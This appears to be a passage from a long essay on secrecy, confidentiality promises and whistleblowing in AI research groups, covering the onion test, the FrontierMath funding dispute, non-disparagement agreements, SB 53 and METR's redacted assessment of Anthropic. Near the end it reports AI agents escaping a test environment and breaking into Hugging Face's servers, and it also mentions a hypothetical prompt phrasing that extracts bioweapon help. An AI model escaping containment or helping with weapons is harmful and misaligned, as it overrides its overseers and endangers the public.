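Arnold's warning that casual promises leave most people guilty applies even to fairly discreet staff. Suppose each of an institute's 30 employees has casually promised to keep 20 secrets and has a 95% chance of keeping each one. Each employee then has only a 36% chance of keeping all 20, so about 19 of the 30 will break at least one promise.

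An institute can't dismiss 19 people, so it usually ignores the leaks. But the rule is still in the staff handbook, and a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can probably find that the critic once said too much, an accusation that is hard to answer because it is true. Staff soon learn that punishment depends on whether the manager likes them, and the rule stops discouraging leaks. It also does the most harm to people who admit their mistakes, since nobody has to search for evidence against them.

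The same problem can arise between organisations. Conjecture acknowledged that trust between groups with secrecy policies relied mostly on the threat that anyone who leaked an agreed secret would permanently ruin their reputation. It thought this would be enough while the field was small. Such a threat works when leaks are rare, but if most groups have leaked something minor, only those that already have enemies will be permanently disgraced.

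Many useful rules have this weakness. Speed limits slow traffic down even though most drivers have broken one and the police can choose whom to stop, and a casual promise probably makes people somewhat more careful too. But speeding fines are small and roughly known in advance, while breaking a confidence can end someone's career in one case and have no consequences in another, because nobody agreed beforehand how serious the promise was. Institutes would get most of the benefit, with much less room for abuse, if they asked for real promises only about the few matters where they would punish anyone who broke one.

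Overpromising also harms organisations that had no part in it. Bok compares trust to air, which many activities can pollute until everyone suffers. Someone whose report leaked from one institute will be slower to believe the next one that promises confidentiality, even if it has checked its staff carefully.

### Hiding something without misleading anyone

Keeping a promise to one person may lead an organisation to deceive another. Bok distinguishes deceit from betrayal, by which she means going back on one's word. She thinks every society restrains both, whereas limits on secrecy are newer and less universal. Kirkus Reviews noted that her book *Lying* had presumed lies to be wrong, while its successor, *Secrets*, began by accepting that secrecy is morally ambiguous. Bok finds secrecy much harder to defend when it shields violence, deceit or broken promises.

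An organisation therefore needs a way to tell whether its silence has become deceptive. In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (2022), Messinger and Critch compare a person or institution to an onion, with layers that others see as they get to know the person better or rise within the institution. The person or institution passes the test if each layer "hides but does not mislead about" the information in the next. People may learn new facts as they move inwards, but the kinds of facts they learn shouldn't shock them.

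Suppose someone says they usually keep their health private. They pass if a closer friend later learns that they have gout and diabetes, but fail if the friend learns that they sell cocaine, because a remark about health gave no hint of that sort of secret. Someone also fails if they ask permission to take notes on a conversation and then mock each point in a group chat with 12 people. They would have passed if they had mentioned that they also wanted to share their unfiltered thoughts with colleagues.

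Andrew Critch, who devised the test, thinks institutions fail it more out of politeness than out of intent to deceive. They leave whatever might cause offence out of what they tell outsiders, so it builds up among the things only insiders know. Telling outsiders what kind of information is being withheld takes work, and doing so without alarming them takes more. Chana Messinger uses the test in reverse, thinking about what would shock an outsider and making sure it won't. A research institute could do the same by asking new employees, after a month, what they wish they had known before they joined.

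The test has a gap, because whether people are shocked depends on what they already expect. Messinger and Critch accept that if mocking group chats were normal, nobody would need to mention them. An institute could therefore pass the test while behaving badly if everyone in its field already assumes the worst. Even a true notice can leave people with the wrong idea. One reader of the post imagined a friend who says that their finances are private. The reader guesses that the friend is poor, repeatedly offers to help pay for dinner, and is annoyed to discover that the friend is rich.

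Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* deals with a harder problem, since it accepts that a very honest person would sometimes lie, for example to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in the attic. It proposes that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and that they answer truthfully when asked what sort of situation would make them lie. Yudkowsky insists that admitting when they would lie doesn't by itself permit them to do so. They must also be willing to defend the lie in public as one that even an unusually honest person ought to tell.

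The code also protects people who do have something to hide. Questioners may ask about types of situation but may not design their questions to uncover a particular fact, and anyone who feels interrogated may decline to answer. Yudkowsky doubts whether the code is simple enough for a community to follow, and says he would withdraw the idea if it failed in practice.

Conjecture borrowed the word for something more modest. Its clause covers withholding information, not lying. Under it, staff who admit that a policy restricts them should also explain why the policy exists. This is closer to the onion test than to Yudkowsky's code, and most organisations could adopt it right away.

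Admitting that something is confidential can give the secret away. Conjecture, for example, treats even its interest in a published training method as hazardous. Suppose it has tried one such method, and a visitor who has been discussing several with an employee asks about that one. If the employee says that a policy prevents an answer, the visitor knows which method to look at, but saying no would be a lie. Messinger concedes that there are probably situations like this, in which refusing to confirm or deny isn't enough and too much attention to integrity would expose a secret.

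Yudkowsky's exception for extreme cases is dangerous for people who study human extinction. Almost any of their secrets could matter enormously on some chain of reasoning, so the exception might cover most of what they do. Lying would also achieve little if they followed the rest of the code. They would have to tell anyone who asked that they lie about training methods, so a "no" would deceive only people who hadn't asked. For everyone else, it would carry no more information than "no comment".

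The better solution is an earlier and broader admission. The employee can say at the start of the visit that Conjecture never discusses which training methods it uses or finds interesting, published or not. This lets the visitor know what kind of information is missing without singling out any method. It also makes the conversation duller, because the employee has to stay silent even about dozens of methods that Conjecture has never considered.

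### The FrontierMath episode

In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI had to apologise for keeping secret who had paid for FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. All the problems were new and unpublished, so that no model could have been trained on them. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test, and that the public hadn't heard about this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3.

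More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. According to a contractor's post on LessWrong, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they did not know about OpenAI's involvement even after the announcement. They had signed non-disclosure agreements about the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. Epoch was supplying most of the answers to OpenAI while the mathematicians were protecting the problems from AI companies. The contractor said that Epoch had also told them not to email one another about their work.

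Epoch gave its account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and to all the solutions except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising for testing models independently. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

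The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement the following month.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied to the contractor that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing both who was paying and OpenAI's access to much of the data. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder and treated openness with the mathematicians as non-negotiable. By Epoch's own account, though, the contract didn't stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of them, but not systematically and without naming the company. Once OpenAI gave permission, Epoch announced the partnership, but it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could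 see them until a month later, after a public complaint.

Epoch had to keep OpenAI's confidence while being open with its contributors, and it kept more secret than the contract required. It also failed the onion test, which it could have passed by telling every mathematician at the start, in one sentence, that an AI company it couldn't name was paying for the work. It is less clear whether Epoch could have added that the company would own the problems, since Besiroglu said that the contract covered OpenAI's access too. If not, Epoch could still have said that there were terms it wasn't free to describe, and let each mathematician decide whether to take part.

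Some people wondered what harm had been done, since AI companies already have plenty of difficult problems to train on. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on FrontierMath, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company hadn't used the problems to guide the development of o3. One contributor asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to the agreement. Critics also pointed out that a company can benefit from a good test without training on it, by scoring each experimental model on it and keeping whatever raises the score. Some contributors may have wanted to help warn the world of dangerous AI without helping anyone build it. Even if OpenAI kept its word, those contributors had lost the chance to refuse, just as the researcher with the misconduct report had.

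Epoch promised to contact the mathematicians individually. It also promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists funders with dates and amounts, such as about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The list helps people judge Epoch's independence, but it doesn't show who can read a contributor's work, so the promise about access matters more to a mathematician deciding whether to help.

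Epoch's staff had also become more careful about promises. When someone asked whether AI companies would have access to its next benchmark, a staff member guessed that Epoch would keep it private as far as was feasible, and stressed that this was not a commitment on Epoch's behalf. Several readers wanted a firmer answer, but Epoch had not yet decided, so a guarantee would have been another assurance it had no grounds to give.

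## When a confidence should be broken

Even people who are good at keeping confidences should break some of them, usually because the secret protects someone who is harming others. Suppose a senior researcher bullies junior colleagues, and five of them each confide one incident to a different friend. Each story might have an innocent explanation, such as a bad week. The friends can't compare notes without breaking confidence, so none of them learns that there were five incidents.

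Suppose each friend starts with a 5% suspicion that the researcher is a bully, and an incident like this is three times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. One story raises the suspicion to 14%, which hardly justifies doing anything. All five stories together, if they are independent, would raise it to 93%. Comparing stories could also clear the researcher, if the friends discovered that all five describe the same argument.

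Arnold has met a couple of people who exploited his willingness to keep secrets. They pressed for confidentiality in a way that made it harder for a whole community to notice that they were harming people.

### An exception announced in advance

Arnold now adds an exception to every promise of privacy. If he comes to believe that someone is manipulating and harming people, he may reveal some of what they told him, in as controlled and honourable a way as he can. People who confide in him rely on his judgement, but they know this beforehand and can decide to say nothing. Someone who promises privacy unconditionally and later makes an exception breaks that promise, even if doing so is right.

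Keeping one secret often means keeping many related details secret, which can spoil an otherwise innocent conversation with someone else. Arnold would also like some freedom to mention such details when it would clearly hurt nobody, though he warns that these decisions can leave people feeling betrayed. This milder exception is harder to justify, because it mostly serves convenience and the person keeping the secret can usually ask permission.

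An obvious objection is that the main clause weakens the promise, because "manipulating" is vague and the listener decides what it covers. In theory, though, the clause should mostly deter manipulators. Suppose a listener would invoke it against half of the manipulators who confide in them and only 2% of everyone else. An honest person who accepts the clause then gives up far less protection than a manipulator does.

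But honest people far outnumber manipulators. If 50 of every 1,000 people who confide are manipulators, the listener would expose 25 of them along with 19 of the 950 honest people, so 43% of the disclosures would be mistakes. Honest people with enemies are most at risk, since the listener may mistake a rumour for a pattern. The clause may also discourage someone who has behaved badly from asking for help to stop.

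Medicine and law have narrower exceptions, which anyone can read before they confide. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's confidence to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", but generally not to expose a past violent crime. In California, since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, therapists have had a duty to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. Courts and professional bodies can review whether a lawyer or therapist applied the exception properly, but nobody reviews Arnold's decisions.

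These rules would miss most of what worries Arnold, because a manipulator can do a lot of damage without threatening anyone's life. An institute could borrow from both approaches by listing the harms that release a listener from a promise, such as violence, sexual misconduct, fraud and punishing people who complain. It could also require the listener to convince a second person before disclosing. If that person judged independently and as well as the listener, only about 3% of disclosures would expose honest people, though the two would catch just a quarter of the manipulators. In practice the second person hears the story from the listener, so the improvement would be smaller.

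Another option is to let people leave sealed complaints with someone outside the institute, who opens them only when two complaints name the same person. The five junior colleagues would have discovered one another after the second complaint. This system would not help a lone victim, who would still need an ordinary way to complain.

### Agreements that forbid criticism

Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based entirely on public facts. A former employee who had signed one couldn't call the AI company's published safety report poor. Information hazards can't justify a ban that broad, and Conjecture's own secrecy policy did not accept mere embarrassment as a reason for secrecy.

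In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention that they had promised. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million.

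Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Within days OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clause, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. It is only mildly reassuring that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, because a threat can keep people quiet as long as they believe it.

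Habryka then wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked some staff to sign hidden agreements of this kind. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied there that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had, he said, routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic was removing them, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

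Permission to mention the agreement matters because outsiders treat silence as evidence about a company. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that each person who leaves has a 20% chance of publicly criticising it if it is careless and a 2% chance if it is careful. If ten people leave and none criticises it, the outsider should lower their estimate of the chance that it is careless from 50% to 12%.

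If all ten have signed an agreement not to criticise, their silence is no evidence, and the outsider should stay at 50%. An outsider who knows about the agreement can make that correction, but one who doesn't will be left at 12%, reassured by silence that the company paid for. Any praise is misleading too, since signatories may compliment the company but not complain about it. In the onion test's terms, an open agreement hides the criticism, while a hidden one misleads people about whether there is any.

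Hidden agreements also hurt companies that don't use them. If the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that any given company has silenced its former staff, ten quiet departures lower the suspicion only to 38%, so a careful company benefits less from having nothing to hide. Statements like Habryka's, that he has signed no agreement he can't mention, restore some of the lost information.

### The law in late 2026

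In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Since then California has passed a law that covers some of those risks, and Congress has considered a broader one.

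| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees of any employer | Violations of law | Government bodies, managers, internal investigators |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of leading AI developers who deal with serious safety risks | Catastrophic risks, even if lawful | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators |
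| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors of almost any employer | Violations of law, security flaws, and failures to deal with serious dangers from AI | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, the employer |
| European Union directive | Employees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants | Breaches of listed EU laws | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
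| United Kingdom law | Workers, including most agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety | The employer, regulators and, under strict conditions, others |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

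LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, points out that an employee may find it very hard to tell whether a new danger meets this threshold. An employee who foresees 49 deaths apparently gets no protection for reporting a catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't make clear which employees count as "responsible" for serious safety risks. The term could include everyone who works on information security, but a court might limit it to a few members of the safety team.

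However, any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself under California's general law. The Act forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires the largest ones to follow their published safety plans. An engineer with no safety duties may therefore be better protected by law when reporting that a company broke its own plan than when reporting the danger the plan was meant to prevent.

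Employers can't use a contract to prevent the disclosures that SB 53 protects, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An agreement like OpenAI's old one could no longer stop covered staff from going to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not expressly protect telling the public. The law also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

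The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every eleven minutes. An employee can also sue for damages, and SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer. This shift may matter more than the fine, because an employer can almost always offer another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI and safety staff it dismissed in 2026, for example, still disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

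#### Staff of nonprofit research groups

SB 53 doesn't exempt nonprofits, but few if any nonprofit research groups train models large enough for it to apply. So it doesn't protect staff at an institute like MIRI or METR who warn of a danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report a violation. New York's law is broader, and LawAI notes that it covers significant harm to even a single person.

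The federal bill would do more for these groups. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act defines an employer as almost anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, which should include most nonprofits. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

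Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. In November members of Congress were still pressing for additions to the defence bill. Democrats won both houses that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

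Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state AI laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden SB 53. After criticism, the company said it would revise that part, according to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The general California law is much less exposed to preemption because it isn't about AI.

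The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive applies to private employers, including nonprofits, though generally only those with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, a protection LawAI thinks would be useful around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But the directive concerns breaches of EU law, so it may not help someone who fears a lawful experiment.

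Britain protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is lawful, as long as they reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. Conjecture's staff in London could therefore report some lawful dangers with legal protection that staff at a similar institute in California would not have had.

### When the warning is itself dangerous

Suppose Lena works on the safety team of a large AI company in California. She finds a way of phrasing requests that makes the company's public model give expert help with building a biological weapon. Her manager agrees that the flaw is real, but wants to leave it unfixed until the next version, a year away. Lena has promised to keep the company's secrets, and a full description of the flaw would show readers how to exploit it.

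She can divide what she knows into the fact that a serious flaw exists, the harm it could do, and the method. Almost nobody outside the company needs the method, but disclosing even the first two is an attention hazard.

The company's board is the safest audience, because the company already has the information and can fix the flaw. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the whistleblower every month and share disclosures at least every quarter with officers and directors, except those the whistleblower accuses. A quarterly report may reach directors too late, so Lena should ask for an urgent meeting. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who made an anonymous report, and that nothing explicitly forbids them from trying.

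The Attorney General is independent of the company. Under SB 53, employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and officials must consider public safety before passing them to other parts of government. Lena can probably show that the danger is specific by describing its consequences, and offer to demonstrate the method in person to an expert the office trusts. But the Attorney General has no clear power to intervene when a company has broken no law. If the company has broken its published safety plan, Lena should report that too, because the office can then act on a violation.

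A public warning would put the most pressure on the company, but SB 53 doesn't expressly protect it. Including the method would give it to the attackers she was worried about, but without it outsiders couldn't check her claim and the company could deny it.

We can compare these choices using invented numbers. Suppose that each month the flaw stays open, there is a 1% chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. The board has an even chance of getting it fixed after one month, and the Attorney General has an even chance after two. If neither succeeds, it stays open for the whole year. A public warning that omits the method always gets it fixed after a month, but raises the risk during that month to 5%. The last column repeats the calculation with an ordinary monthly risk of 3%.

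| What Lena does | Chance of catastrophe if the monthly risk is 1% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Tells only the board | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Tells only the Attorney General | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| Warns the public at once | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Tells the board, then the Attorney General, then the public, until someone fixes it | 3.2% | 7.0% |

At the lower risk, Lena should start with the people who can fix the flaw quietly and go further only if they fail. At the higher risk, each quiet attempt takes too long, and she should warn the public at once. This assumes the company can fix the flaw. If it had released the model for anyone to download, nobody could recall the copies, and a public warning might attract attackers without removing the danger.

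The EU directive takes a similar approach to the breaches it covers. Whistleblowers may generally go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, would add a similar rule to the American bill, protecting public disclosure when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Without such a rule, American employees have the least legal protection when the danger is urgent and a public warning could help most.

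If Lena worked for a nonprofit that had found the flaw by testing the model from outside, she could report it to the company without sharing the method with anyone else. But SB 53 wouldn't give her access to the company's internal reporting channel. It also wouldn't protect her if she went to the Attorney General about a danger that didn't involve breaking the law, and her own director dismissed her for it for fear of offending the company.

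## Redaction and disclosure between AI companies and outside evaluators

Some AI companies now invite outside evaluators to look for dangers and publish what they find. The evaluators see material the company would never release, and in return the company gets a say over which details they publish. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that its evaluators would "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of its models. METR's assessment three weeks later included the conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

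### The terms of access

METR set out its terms in a post of 14 October 2026 on how it assesses risk. The company being assessed may redact any non-public information from METR's published account, but it can't rewrite the findings. METR may say that the company made redactions, and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted information. The consultant Markus Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions at Anthropic.

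The right to mention redactions lets METR withhold details without misleading readers about their absence, as the onion test requires. Without that right, METR could end up publishing a report that looked complete after a company had removed every worrying detail.

In return, METR's staff accept limits on what they say. Under the confidentiality policy METR described in February 2026, they may comment on AI developers only from public information. Researchers call each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to colleagues who know which company made it. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as confirming that it doesn't have access to one model, which helps outsiders work out which models it does have. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in live mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

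These duties make the published report unusually important, because a METR researcher who has seen something alarming can't even hint at it on a podcast. The public will learn of it only from the report, if at all, and the company has a right to remove details from that report.

Redactions used to matter less. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from the public version: details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it was reasonable for a company to review such a report, which METR hadn't intended as formal oversight. That defence of company review is weaker now, because by late 2026 Anthropic was citing METR's access as part of how Anthropic would be held to account.

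Someone also has to judge whether a redaction matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot exercise with several companies, METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Redactions had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR had not flagged them because it didn't consider the details relevant enough to its conclusions.

Small redactions can together remove a lot of the evidence a reader needs to check the work. If METR removed ten examples, each might be only 1.2 times as likely to occur if a risk is serious as if it isn't. Seeing one of them would raise an undecided reader's probability that the risk is serious from 50% to 55%, but seeing all ten, if they were independent, would raise it to 86%. METR can take all ten into account, but the reader sees a confident conclusion with little evidence for it.

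In the same pilot, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. Partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, METR also offered them a "silent exit option", which let a company withdraw without anyone mentioning it. This conceals more than a redaction does, because readers can't distinguish a company that left from one that never joined.

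Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because of that dependence. Gyges says that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Money is therefore probably a weaker source of pressure than the risk of not being invited back.

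### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw test results for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try those models itself.

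METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests, and the result depended heavily on how METR analysed the index scores.

| What METR estimated | Result |
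|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall rate of improvement, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth in the benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

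The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, so it understates how wrong the figure could be. The drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration.

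Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text together describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Some redactions were difficult to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed. METR said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

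How much that matters depends on what readers have to take on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. METR had published the methods of an earlier investigation that Cotra worked on, but not the computer code or the prompts given to AI models. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators could.

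Readers of the Anthropic assessment are in a worse position because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. It is harder for METR to vouch for a disputed interpretation than for a clear measurement, especially when the team was not unanimous.

The headline figure still influenced people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. What Mowshowitz called a naive extrapolation suggested that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, might be less than a year away. The redactions therefore did little to stop the conclusion from spreading, but made it harder for anyone who doubted it to say where METR had gone wrong.

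### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. Anthropic's public position, as reported by Benzinga (2026), was that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic added that it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement.

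According to Brinsa, the private version put the speed-up just below two and described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

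The public statement accurately described Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had warned readers that the estimate was uncertain. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is compatible with 1.3, and few readers would have guessed 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

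This omission is hard to defend as protecting either the public or the business. The sentence admitting that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two contains no method a rival could copy. At most it confirms that AI helps a great deal with AI research, which the public version already said. Anthropic could have published the sentence and still withheld the data behind it.

METR's November estimate doesn't prove the August statement wrong, because the two figures have different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If the rate of improvement rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without that extra help would have been 1.2. AI would have multiplied progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Counting any help AI already gave in the earlier period would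 raise that figure.

The comparison also gives some evidence about METR's independence. METR published a finding that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed while METR's staff still depended on Anthropic for access, which one would not expect from Gyges's argument. But METR's correction appeared about twelve weeks after the August report. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic's models improved as much in those weeks as they would have in more than five months at the earlier pace.

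### Whether a redaction protects the public or the company

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions fits a commercial secret and a hazardous finding equally well. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on both grounds, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. We can't infer which reason mattered more from Anthropic's willingness to show METR the details, since METR isn't a competitor and doesn't build advanced models.

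A company is not necessarily hypocritical if it uses a method for speeding up research while keeping it from rivals, though one might object that a company that really considered the method hazardous would stop using it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and named AI that builds its own successors as his first concern. Anthropic could reply, following Bostrom, that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety measures. But any company in the lead can say this, whether or not it intends to use the lead for safety.

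Cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions are more informative. If the largest companies already use a technique but smaller ones don't, Anthropic gains little commercially by hiding it, though publication might still speed up the field. The reverse is true of hiring plans and spending, which rivals would like to know but couldn't use to train a better model. A reader who knew how many redactions were of each kind could learn a good deal about Anthropic's priorities, but outsiders can't count them as METR can.

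A company has no reason to refuse a good enough offer for a trade secret, but payment doesn't make a hazardous method safer to share. So if Anthropic later licensed one of the redacted methods, or published it once it no longer gave the company an advantage, that would suggest the motive for redacting it had been mainly commercial. This test would come too late for anyone judging the November assessment.

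Readers have more evidence about another possible motive for redaction, avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from both of METR's November publications, yet it let METR publish a calculation from the private August report that made the public version look evasive. A company mainly concerned with its image would probably have removed that calculation first. But Anthropic might also have left it in because it expected METR to disclose the redaction and readers to imagine something worse, in which case METR's terms were working as intended.

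### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A redaction right applies to what an evaluator writes. It doesn't determine what employees may tell the evaluator beforehand, which was one of the issues in OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers.

OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

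The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details.

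Balesni's case seems to have involved other recipients. According to the letter, he was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and was careful to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The reported accounts don't describe what Wang allegedly did.

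Much of what the two sides say about the researchers' conduct could be true at once. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job even if he wasn't authorised to use every document or channel he did. Balesni may have removed everything he considered sensitive and put no secret at risk, but still broken a rule that, like Conjecture's, didn't leave the decision to one person.

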